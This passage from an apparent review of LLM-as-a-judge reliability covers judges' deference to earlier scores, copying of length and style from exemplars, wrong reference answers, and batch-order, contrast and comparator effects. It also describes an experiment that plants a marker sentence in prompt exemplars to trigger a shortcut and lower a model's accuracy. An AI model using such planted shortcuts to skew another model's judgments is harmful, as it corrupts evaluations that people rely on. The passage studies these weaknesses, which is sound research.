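Kapetanovic and colleagues presented their random scores as genuine earlier evaluations, and a judge that believes this has a reason to take them into account. Suppose that the judge's own mark and the earlier one are independent estimates of the same answer's quality, neither systematically too high nor too low. If their errors have variances a and b, the most accurate way to combine them is the copying formula with

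w = a / (a + b).

For two equally reliable judges, w is ½. GPT-4.1's pull of 0.267 on the summary would be ideal if the earlier judge's error variance were about 2.7 times GPT-4.1's. This weight is quite cautious for a real second opinion, so the movement alone does not show that GPT-4.1 was irrational.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, found that an accurate earlier score can help. They had three models review 98 health research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4. When the prompt included the specialists' score, the models matched it exactly more often in all seven set-ups, by 6 to 20 percentage points. The largest model's rate of exact agreement rose from 64 to 84 percent.

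When Preiss and Yang supplied each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the models' final score matched the supplied one only 31.89 percent of the time. A judge that ignored the supplied score would match it 25 percent of the time, because one of the four would always be the one it chose. Most of the papers deserved about a 3, so the models may have followed plausible scores and dismissed the others.

However, when the supplied score corrected an overgenerous mark, the written reviews still covered only about a quarter of the weaknesses that the specialists had raised. A person who checks such a review sees a more accurate score without most of the evidence for it.

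The compliance study is harder to interpret because the supplied labels were always wrong. GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 items correctly without an earlier label, and the older model classified 219 correctly, so the two were about equally reliable. In normal use, about half of the older model's labels would be right, and following those could fix some of GPT-4.1's mistakes. The experiment didn't measure this benefit, only the harm from deferring to wrong labels.

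There are still good reasons to give an earlier judgment less weight than its accuracy suggests. GPT-4.1 repeated 65.77 percent of the older model's mistakes even without seeing that model's label. The two models' errors are not independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. In the scoring experiment, the prompt also described the answer as a revision, so the earlier score would apply to a different text. A failing score for a first draft is poor evidence about a second draft that tries to fix its faults.

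Models do not always give advice the weight it deserves, either. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then showed them an answer from another model with a stated accuracy. Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. If a model is 75 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to

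(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56.

It should therefore be less sure but keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that the models departed from this rule by giving opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice. The models also changed an answer less often when it was shown to them as their own. The study's main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5 percent when it was hidden.

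Even a judge that weighs an earlier score perfectly can be a poor choice for a second opinion. Suppose a company averages the first judge's score with the score of a second judge who has seen it. If w is 0.267, the first judge's score contributes 63 percent of the average and the second judge's own assessment 37 percent. The company would do better to collect the two scores separately and choose the weights itself. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) compare this kind of separation to clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often do not know which treatment each one received. In their experiments, judges rated identical answers differently when the prompt also showed views on the question attributed to six named people, and different judges' ratings moved in opposite directions.

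## Experiments on copied length, style and content

A graded example includes the work as well as its score, unlike an earlier score alone, but it does not show which features of the work affected the score.

### What a single exemplar leaves open

Suppose the exemplar is a long, formal and correct answer marked 5 out of 5. A judge could conclude that long answers earn a 5, that formal ones do, or that correct ones do. All three rules fit the exemplar, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them. A second exemplar can help if it has some of these features but not others. The last two columns of the table show two possible second exemplars.

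| Possible rule | First exemplar only | Add a short, formal, correct answer marked 5 | Add a long, formal, wrong answer marked 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers earn a 5 | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Formal answers earn a 5 | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Correct answers earn a 5 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The short answer rules out only length. The wrong answer rules out both length and formality, but still allows combined rules, such as "correct and long". Adding a short, informal, correct answer marked 5 alongside the wrong one would leave correctness as the only one of these features that explains the marks. The original exemplar has to stay, because without it the other two would also fit the rule "short answers earn a 5".

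Exemplars are usually not the only influence on a model's judgments. The prompt may also include instructions to mark for accuracy, and training affects which answers the model favors. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which rule a model follows when its exemplars fit several.

### Shortcuts in classification

Most of these experiments had models sort texts into categories, not judge anyone's work. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled texts that fitted two rules equally well. In one set, the texts labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for either sentiment or subject. They then tested the models on texts for which the two rules gave different labels, such as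 positive restaurant reviews.

Both versions generally relied more on sentiment than on subject, length or punctuation. On tasks comparing two texts, the version without instruction training tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning more often.

Si and colleagues then replaced eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the intended rule. When that rule was less natural, such as length, the instruction-trained model followed it on about 52 percent of the test texts, up from 30.5 percent. The model still followed the other rule nearly half the time, so an example that contradicts a rule may not stop a model from using it.

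Length can influence some of a model's answers even when the model relies mainly on meaning, so these results don't show that models rarely pick up length from exemplars. Schoch and Ji tested for this influence in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, using five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights and seven data sets with two labels each. The tasks were recognizing sentiment, paraphrases, and whether one text follows from another.

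Most prompts had 16 exemplars, eight from the longest texts with one label and eight from the shortest texts with the other. In one paraphrase data set, the exemplars averaged about 84 words for one label and about 28 for the other. Schoch and Ji also tested the reverse arrangement and randomly chosen exemplars, and compared accuracy across six groups of test items sorted by length.

The models were less accurate when an item's length differed from that of the exemplars with the same correct label. For instance, if all the "true" exemplars were long, the models were more likely to mislabel a short item whose correct label was "true". In one data set, an average difference in length of two or three words between the labels was enough to produce a bias.

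The number of exemplars mattered more than the size of the difference in length. The bias generally appeared at around eight exemplars and grew as Schoch and Ji added more, although the length gap was widest with only two. They did not test a single exemplar. One exemplar cannot show that long texts get one label and short texts another, so these results do not establish that a single long exemplar leads a judge to reward length.

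They also tried to use examples in the prompt to remove a length bias that a model had learned from further training on 200 texts. Randomly chosen examples worked well. Examples that reversed the pairing of length and label gave the model the opposite bias, so using only short good answers and long bad ones is a risky way to correct a judge that favors long answers.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that a single exemplar had an effect, though it was one of eight in the prompt. They planted a marker, such as the sentence "This is a shortcut.", at the end of exemplars with one label and added it to test items with the other label. In their main experiment, which used four exemplars per prompt, the accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, fell from 96 to 62 percent on a set of film reviews. Adding the sentence to the exemplars but not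 to the test items lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, so most of the drop came from the sentence appearing in both.

With eight exemplars, planting the sentence in just one lowered accuracy more than planting it in half of them. This may have been a fairly simple kind of copying. The planted sentence came just before the label, so induction heads could have produced the effect. Inferring a rule about good writing would be more complicated for a judge.

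The experiments with writing style are closer to the example of a formal answer. Accuracy also fell noticeably when the marker was Shakespearean or biblical English. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable to shortcuts, but their results are uneven. On product reviews, the planted sentence lowered accuracy by 59 points for the 2.7-billion-weight OPT model and by 35 for the 13-billion-weight one. Schoch and Ji found that the effect of length did not vary consistently with model size. Neither study tested a model with more than 13 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current judges.

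Exemplars can also change how a model treats different groups of people. In *The Silent Amplifier* (2026), Guo, Gao and colleagues had models identify the emotion in sentences about people with male or female names or pronouns. Without exemplars, OPT-6.7B recognized sadness in 52 percent of the sad sentences about women and 68 percent of those about men. With exemplars, the rate rose to 88 percent for women and fell to 42 percent for men.

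This is an extreme case, which Guo and colleagues examined because the model's results varied so much between draws of examples. When the examples were chosen at random, the model's overall accuracy for the two groups differed by 4 points on average and by 13 in the worst draw. They attribute the larger gaps to spurious correlations, meaning associations unrelated to the task. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not show that the examples themselves linked sadness with women. To test this, researchers would have to set the association deliberately, as Schoch and Ji did with length.

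### Separating copying from a general preference

All these experiments measured category labels, and their results may not carry over to marks for quality. Many judges also give long answers higher marks when the prompt contains no exemplar, so they have not copied that preference from an exemplar.

One way to separate the two is to use a long exemplar and a short one that are equally correct and have the same mark. The judge marks the same answers twice, once with each exemplar. For each round, let G be the average mark for long answers minus the average for short ones. The exemplar's contribution is then

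G(long exemplar) − G(short exemplar).

If long answers score 0.8 points higher than short ones when the exemplar is long, and 0.5 points higher when it is short, the exemplar's length accounts for the 0.3-point difference. The judge's general preference for length is part of both gaps, so subtracting one gap from the other cancels it out. The same method would work for formality or any other feature of style.

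### Judges that follow a wrong reference answer

In experiments on judging, the evidence is stronger for content than for style, but it comes from reference answers rather than exemplars. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected experts' verdicts on 1,200 model answers to questions about finance, mathematics and reasoning. Five models then judged whether the answers were correct, with different reference answers in the prompt. People made the wrong references by editing the correct ones to reach a different final answer in roughly the same style.

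The table shows agreement with the experts on questions that GPT-4o had been able to answer.

| Reference in the prompt | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by a person | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Reference for a different question | 0.50 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The judges rejected many correct answers when they were given a wrong reference. The correct and wrong references had a similar style, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.21 must come mainly from their content. An unrelated reference made no clear difference overall, which suggests that the judges were not just reacting to the presence of another answer.

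The judges sometimes detected the mistake in the wrong reference and overruled it. But Krumdick and colleagues found that when judges did not follow the reference, it was mostly because of reasoning errors, such as treating the reference as agreeing with an answer when it did not.

Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning. A judge can also do worse with a reference it wrote itself than with none. On questions that GPT-4o could not answer, its kappa for choosing the correct answer from two was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own reference and 0.83 with one written by a person.

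Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, report what looks like the opposite problem. They told 13 judges to grade answers to factual questions against a reference, then replaced the correct reference with a false one. An answer that matched the false reference now counted as correct, and the true answer as incorrect. Many judges failed to follow the reference, especially when the false answer was a random name or term of the right general type. The drops in accuracy were smaller when the false answer was plausible. These are the results for one set of science questions:

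| Judge | Drop with a random false reference (points) | Drop with a plausible false reference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The two studies define a mistake differently. Krumdick and colleagues compared the verdicts with the truth, so they counted it as an error when a judge followed a wrong reference. Lee and colleagues compared the verdicts with the supplied reference, so they counted it as an error when a judge rejected a false answer that matched it. A small drop in the table therefore means that the judge followed the false reference. GPT-5 did this almost every time, which is good instruction-following but means that an error in an answer key would lead it to give wrong verdicts.

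The results are also compatible because a random false answer often contradicts the judge's knowledge, while the references that Krumdick and colleagues edited were long and mostly plausible. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed a replacement reference about as well as the original when the replacement matched their own belief. They also added exemplars to GPT-4o's prompt to show how to grade against the reference. On the science questions, this hardly changed the drop with random false references, which went from 48.7 to 49.2 points. A direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the drop to 34.1 points.

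### Correct references that cover too little

Even an error-free reference can mislead a judge that treats it as the only acceptable answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that had been labeled wrong on the basis of incomplete references, although human annotators found them factually correct. Judges that saw only those references gave the answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 from judges that saw retrieved facts instead. The references had already failed in these cases, so the gap is weak evidence about the average answer. But in a wider sample of 624 answers, grading by reference produced 66 verdicts that were too strict and only 5 that were too lenient.

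A reference answer is more likely to mislead a judge when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge looked for factual errors in summaries of articles. When it was also given a correct summary of the same article, the judge flagged 85 percent of correct sentences as errors, up from 80 percent without it. On questions with one right answer, a reference raised the average of the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.645 to 0.919, partly because a correct answer usually repeats the reference.

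An exemplar answers a different question, so a judge has less reason to look for its content in the item. A judge that looked for it anyway would make a similar mistake, such as taking a mark off the answer about the sky for not mentioning density.

### Copied criticisms

Many exemplars include a comment explaining the mark, which the judge can also copy. Suppose the answer about ice comes with the comment "Correct, but does not explain why the molecules sit further apart." A judge might then criticize the answer about the sky for not explaining why air scatters blue light more than red, which would be fair because the answer leaves this out. But if another student did explain it and the judge still made the same criticism, the judge would have copied the criticism from the exemplar.

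The classification experiments by Si and colleagues suggest that comments on the examples can strongly affect which feature a model uses. They added a fixed explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1". When the intended rule was one of the less natural features, the instruction-trained model followed it on about 64 percent of the test texts, compared with 52 percent when half the examples ruled out the alternative and 55 percent when an instruction named the feature. The experiment did not test whether the model would claim to see a feature that was absent.

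A direct test in judging would keep the exemplar and its mark the same and change only the criticism in the comment. Human markers would first identify which of the new answers had each fault. If the judge wrongly criticized answers for a missing explanation more often after a comment about missing explanations than after one about spelling, it would be copying the criticism. Comparing the marks those answers received after each comment would show whether the copied criticism had lowered them.

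## Experiments on order, neighbouring items and rankings

In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that reordering exemplars without changing their texts or labels shifted the accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models by up to 30 percentage points.

Order affects newer models less, but it still matters. The last example in the prompt influenced GPT-3.5's essay marks but hardly changed GPT-4's. In the study by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, reordering the labelled film reviews changed up to a third of a newer model's predictions. That share is not directly comparable with the 30 points from 2022, because many answers can change while accuracy stays the same.

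A prompt with a single exemplar has no exemplar order to vary. But judges often assess many items in one prompt or conversation, so each item has neighbours and a position in the sequence.

### Judging items in batches

Batches save money because the instructions appear only once per batch. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut costs by more than 80 percent and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. In their own experiment, they looked at individual decisions instead.

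The study used five open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and three tasks: rating the harm in social media comments, grading short student answers, and giving reviews a star rating. For each task, every model judged 2,000 items one at a time and also in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. A cut-off turned the ratings into decisions, such as whether to flag a comment.

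When Xie and Alanwar moved the items to new random batches, 11 to 22 percent of the decisions on harm and grading changed. Some decisions change with almost any edit to a prompt, so they also tested renaming the items' labels and rewording the instructions. The larger of these two effects was a change in 4 to 8 percent of decisions, which leaves 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points that trivial edits do not explain.

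The models' ability to tell good items from bad hardly changed. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010. These are the results for four of the models on the harm task:

| Model | Decisions changed by new batches | AUROC, alone and in batches | Comments flagged, alone and in batches |
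|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 0.781, 0.777 | 58%, 60% |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% | 0.827, 0.835 | 49%, 31% |
| Granite | 15.7% | 0.824, 0.834 | 59%, 43% |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% | 0.805, 0.772 | 48%, 48% |

Gemma-4 and Granite flagged far fewer comments in batches than individually, although they ranked the comments slightly better in batches. GLM-4 flagged the same share either way, but about one in six of its decisions depended on the batch.

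Accuracy can miss such changes because it depends only on how many decisions are wrong, not on which ones. Suppose a judge sees the same items batched in two different ways and gets 30 percent wrong each time, with 22 percent wrong both times. Another 8 percent are wrong only in the first batching and 8 percent only in the second, so 16 percent of the decisions differ while accuracy stays at 70 percent.

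Larger models changed their decisions somewhat less often. For four models with 14 to 32 billion weights, new batches changed 6 to 15 percent of the harm and grading decisions. The task mattered more than model size. On star ratings, an easy task for the five smaller models, only 2.9 to 3.9 percent of decisions changed. High confidence gave limited protection on the harder tasks. Among items that a model judged with high confidence when they were presented alone, 6 to 21 percent of decisions still changed between batches.

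Even with only five items in a prompt, 9 to 16 percent of the harm and grading decisions differed from those the models made on single items. Hida and colleagues similarly found that 1 to 27 percent of screening decisions changed when papers were judged in batches of 20 instead of one at a time.

Part of the change caused by batching is systematic rather than random noise. For 3.5 to 10.2 percent of the items, the model made the same decision in all three random batches and the opposite decision when it judged the item alone. This does not mean that the decision on the item alone was correct.

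### Order, slot and neighbours

A new batch changes three things for an item: which other items share the prompt, the order in which those neighbours appear, and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar separated these influences with four changes to a batch:

| Change | Order of neighbours | Item's slot | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the neighbours around the item | New | Same | Same |
| Reorder the whole batch | New | New | Same |
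| Keep the slot and replace the neighbours | New | Same | New |
| Draw a new random batch | New | New | New |

A new random batch differs from a reordered one only in its neighbours, so the difference between their effects is the contribution of the neighbours alone. Likewise, the difference between the effects of a new random batch and the "keep the slot" condition is the contribution of the slot alone. The rest of the effect comes from the order of the neighbours and from the interaction between slot and neighbours.

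On harm and grading, the order of the neighbours accounted for 42 to 69 percent of the total, the slot for 9 to 32 percent, and the choice of neighbours for 1 to 25 percent. In a larger follow-up, where models judged the same batches in nine different orders, the choice of neighbours accounted for 11 to 22 percent. Judging a batch in several orders and taking a vote cannot remove this share.

The order of the neighbouring items matters more than which items they are, and the verdicts already written may be part of the reason. Reordering the neighbours changed only 4.0 percent of decisions for items in the first slot, compared with 10 to 12 percent in the other slots tested. The model writes the first verdict before any others, but each later verdict follows a list of earlier ones, which changes when the neighbours are reordered.

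Xie and Alanwar tested this by stopping a model just before it wrote an item's verdict and editing what came before. When they replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch but kept the neighbours' texts, 7 to 23 percent of the decisions changed. Replacing the texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26 percent. Both edits leave the model with verdicts that do not match their texts, and that mismatch may itself confuse the model. Replacing texts and verdicts together changed 9 to 22 percent, less than the sum of the separate effects.

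The first of these edits resembles relabelling exemplars, so its effect suggests that a judge's own earlier verdicts can influence its later ones much as supplied verdicts do. But counting changed decisions does not show whether verdicts moved toward or away from those on neighbouring items.

### Why small shifts change many decisions

Xie and Alanwar explain the gap between the stable AUROC and the unstable decisions with a threshold model. Each item has a hidden score, and the judge says yes when the score exceeds a fixed line. The score varies between items because some are more harmful or more correct than others, and it also varies with the context. Let D be the context's share of the total variance. If scores follow a bell curve and the judge says yes to half the items, the share of decisions that differ between two random contexts is

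arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π.

| Context's share of the variance (D) | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 24% | 23% |

The square root appears because the number of items close enough to the line to change sides grows with the typical size of the shift, which is its standard deviation, the square root of its variance. If the context contributes only 1 percent of the variance, its standard deviation is still a tenth of the total standard deviation.

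AUROC, by contrast, falls roughly in proportion to D itself, so a small D barely affects it. In the experiment, D was between 6 and 24 percent for harm and grading. For these values, the formula gives about the range of changed decisions that Xie and Alanwar observed. For star ratings, D was below 1 percent.

### A history of yes or no

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) examined the direction of these effects. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared alone or after 5 to 50 other questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes", or evenly split.

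Temkit's bias score is the probability of a target answer with the history minus its probability without it. The target is "yes" after mostly "yes" answers and "no" after the other two kinds of history. A negative score after mostly "no" answers therefore means that the models said "no" less often. The last column converts the scores accordingly:

| Earlier answers | Average bias score | Change in "yes" answers |
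|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Temkit interprets the negative scores as a pull toward "no" in the abstract and main discussion, which contradicts the definition. Other results in the paper support the definition. GPT-4.1 Nano started at a 13 percent probability of "yes" on the code questions, and this rose after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories. In the comments that Temkit lists as most affected, the same model went from ten "no" answers out of ten to ten "yes" answers after a mostly negative history.

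On this reading, any history of judgments made the models more lenient, and they were more lenient after rejections than after approvals, by 6 points on average. This is contrast rather than assimilation. The gap was larger for borderline items. Temkit's regression coefficients imply that "yes" answers to these items rose by about 21 points after mostly "no" answers and by 4 points after mostly "yes" answers.

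The general leniency seems to come mainly from earlier judgments and not just from a longer conversation. Temkit checked this on two small models by replacing 50 evenly split judgments with 50 trivia questions. The fall in "no" answers shrank from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

The cause of the contrast is harder to identify, because it could be the earlier verdicts or the earlier items themselves. The verdicts in the histories were accurate, so a history with mostly "no" verdicts also contained mostly bad code, rude comments or unhealthy meals. A mediocre item might look better after such items, whatever their verdicts. Giving the same earlier items different verdicts would separate the two explanations.

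Temkit also had three models judge all 21 items from one subject in a single conversation, so that their own answers formed the history. The share of "no" answers rose from 7 percent near the start to 100 percent by position 14. A judge with no memory of its earlier answers would have produced much the same curve, because the items came in a fixed order of seven clearly good ones, seven borderline ones and seven clearly bad ones. With positions counted from 0, the clearly bad items begin at position 14.

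Temkit acknowledges this problem in an appendix. The comparison with items judged alone also gives reason for doubt, because the average bias score in the fixed sequence was −0.015, not distinguishable from zero. When good and bad items alternated, the trend disappeared, as it would for a judge without memory, but the average score was further from zero, at −0.116. The fixed sequence is therefore little evidence that verdicts build on one another. The controlled histories, in which 50 earlier answers had about the same average effect as 5, are more informative.

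### Acceptance after acceptance

A random order avoids the problem with Temkit's fixed sequence but creates a smaller one. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three commercial models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals. Each model saw all 30 in a single prompt and judged them one by one. Li and Ding repeated this 200 times in different random orders.

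Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 66.6 percent of the proposals that came directly after an acceptance and 73.0 percent of those directly after a rejection, a difference of −6.4 percentage points (95 percent interval −8.9 to −3.9). This suggests contrast, but a judge whose verdicts did not depend on the previous one would also have shown a negative difference.

To see why, suppose the judge always accepts the same k proposals out of 30. After one of them appears, k − 1 of the other 29 are acceptable. After a rejected proposal, all k are still among the other 29. The expected gap is therefore

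(k − 1)/29 − k/29 = −1/29,

or −3.4 points, whatever the value of k. Gemini accepted about 69 percent of proposals overall, which corresponds to a k of about 21. A judge with 21 fixed acceptances would accept 72.4 percent of proposals after a rejection and 69.0 percent after an acceptance, simply because a proposal cannot follow itself.

Shuffling alone could thus produce more than half of the raw gap. The 3.4 points are an upper limit, since the effect shrinks if the judge's verdicts on a given proposal vary at random. If the judge is strict in some batches and lenient in others, acceptances cluster together, which shifts the gap in the opposite direction. The interval for Gemini narrowly excludes −3.4.

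Li and Ding do not subtract this baseline from the raw comparison, which they present only as suggestive. Their main analysis deals with the problem in another way, through a regression of the form

log-odds of acceptance = q + βy + γf + u.

Here q is the quality of the proposal as the judge sees it, y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, f is 1 for the first proposal in a batch, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. Each proposal has its own q. Because the proposals are shuffled and the regression controls for q, the previous verdict should not predict the next one if the judge has no memory, so β should be zero for such a judge.

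The coefficient β, the effect of a preceding acceptance, was negative for all three models (Gemini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini). For Gemini, β was about −0.53, so a borderline proposal with a 50 percent chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 37 percent chance after an acceptance. For Claude, β was about −1.06, which would lower the chance from 50 to 26 percent. Acceptances two and three places earlier lowered the chance further for Claude.

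Being first in a batch had a large effect on Claude's decisions. Li and Ding used the fitted coefficients to simulate batches of six equally good proposals. Claude would accept the first proposal 91 percent of the time and the second only 42 percent, and the rate for later ones would settle at slightly over half. Gemini's simulated acceptance rates were between 66 and 70 percent in every position.

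These results are stronger evidence of contrast than the raw percentages, and the fitted models also predicted most of the patterns in 100 new batches. But all 30 proposals came from one task, and the regression doesn't include the quality of the previous proposal. It therefore cannot show whether the judge is reacting to its own acceptance of the previous proposal or finds the next one weaker because the previous one was good.

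Contrast is the opposite of what copying from exemplars would predict. The judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested accepted more answers when most of the exemplars were accepted ones, and in the experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues, low earlier scores lowered later ones. The difference may arise because an exemplar appears in the prompt as a standard to follow, while proposals in the same batch look like competitors. Xie and Alanwar cite earlier work that also found contrast in batches, when relevant or irrelevant documents came before the one a model had to judge. No experiment here tests directly whether this difference in role matters, by presenting the same item and verdict once as an exemplar and once as a neighbour.

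### Rankings with a fixed comparator

A judge can rank chatbots by comparing them in pairs, but the number of comparisons grows quickly if every pair is included. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so a benchmark with 750 prompts would need 173,250 comparisons. Popular benchmarks therefore compare every other model with one fixed model and rank them by how often they beat it.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of comparator matters. They used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of difficult questions and creative writing tasks. Each model served in turn as the comparator. Five judge models also compared every possible pair of models, which gave a full ranking to check the rankings based on a single comparator against.

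The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best comparator was Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, with a τ of 0.957. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with 0.818. The ranking made with Gemma as comparator put about 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order, and the one made with o3 put about 21 in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was nearly as poor a comparator as o3.

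A very strong comparator gives little information because nearly everyone loses to it. If two models both lose on a prompt, the result does not show which of them wrote the better answer. A very weak comparator has the same problem with wins. For a judge that ranks all the answers consistently and gives only wins and losses, the loss of information is easy to calculate. If k of the other 21 models beat the comparator on a prompt, the result separates each of those k from each of the 21 − k that lost, which makes k(21 − k) of the 210 pairs:

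| Models that beat the comparator | Pairs separated |
|---|---|
| 0 or 21 | 0 |
| 1 or 20 | 20 (10%) |
| 5 or 16 | 80 (38%) |
| 10 or 11 | 110 (52%) |

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. The judges could also rate a win as slight or clear, which distinguishes some pairs of models that a plain win or loss would not. Even so, two models received different verdicts against o3 only 45 percent of the time on average. The highest figure for any comparator was 61 percent, for the smaller o3 Mini.

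This affects how large a benchmark has to be. Suppose one model does better than another on 55 percent of the prompts where their verdicts differ. Detecting that advantage reliably takes 617 such prompts, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the comparator and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, but Arena-Hard has 750. Adding prompts helped most comparators, but even with the whole benchmark, o3 was still a much worse comparator than the others.

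The choice of comparator mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The best and worst comparators differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in τ against a ranking based on human votes, depending on the judge. When the judges compared every pair, the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

A good comparator has middling strength relative to the models being ranked. Someone who wants to rank the five strongest chatbots needs a comparator of similar strength, so the best choice changes as models improve.

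Benchmark designers call the comparator an anchor, but this has little to do with anchoring in psychology. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the number on a wheel distorted people's estimates. Using a model such as o3 as the comparator would waste most of the comparisons even if the judge were right every time, because the problem is which comparisons the judge has to make. Hiding irrelevant numbers from the judge or warning it to ignore them would therefore not help.

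A comparator can also expose a real inconsistency in the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a judge can rank two models differently depending on the comparator, even when neither model wins or loses against it every time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect most of these cycles to average out over hundreds of prompts.

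## Comparisons with human markers

Changing one part of a prompt shows how far a model's verdicts move, but checking whether they move in the right direction requires human marks. Recent studies have compared whole marking set-ups with human markers. In some, exemplars helped a lot, and in one they corrected the overall level of the marks but did not improve the ranking at all.

### Essays with the right average and the wrong order

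In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues at Durham University tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. One task was to mark scripts, each with five short essays on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people had already marked each script out of 100.

The models marked the essays with no guidance, with the guidance the human markers used, and with that guidance plus five marked exemplars. The exemplars came from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks, which left 55 scripts for the comparison.

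| | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| Models, guidance and exemplars | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The guidance alone made little difference to the average mark. Adding the exemplars brought the average within 2.3 marks of the human average and made the spread narrower than that of the human marks. The next table compares each model with the average human mark for each script. The committee is the average of the five models.

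| Model | Mean absolute error, no guidance | Mean absolute error, exemplars | Spearman correlation, no guidance | Spearman correlation, exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 0.109 | −0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 0.154 | −0.016 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.1 | 3.4 | −0.013 | 0.112 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Grok 4.1 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| Committee | 13.4 | 3.2 | 0.088 | 0.034 |

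The errors fell sharply, but none of the correlations is distinguishable from zero, with or without exemplars.

Yeadon and colleagues give an example of how a marker can match the human average and spread but disagree about which essays are better. Five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and the marker gives the same five marks in reverse order. The average and spread match exactly, but the differences in rank are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, so Σd² is 40 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 240/120 = −1.

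This marker would still have a mean absolute error of 4.8, while someone who gave every essay a 16 would have an error of only 2.4. A marker can therefore get a low error by staying close to the average, without being able to tell the essays apart.

The same benchmark can be estimated for the Durham scripts. Between the 5th and 95th percentiles, the exemplars' average human marks ranged from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20, or 61 to 71 out of 100. If these averages follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 10 / 3.29 ≈ 3.0, and giving every script the average mark would produce an error of about 0.8 × 3.0 = 2.4 marks. Every model's error was larger than this, even with exemplars.

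### How much the human marks can reveal

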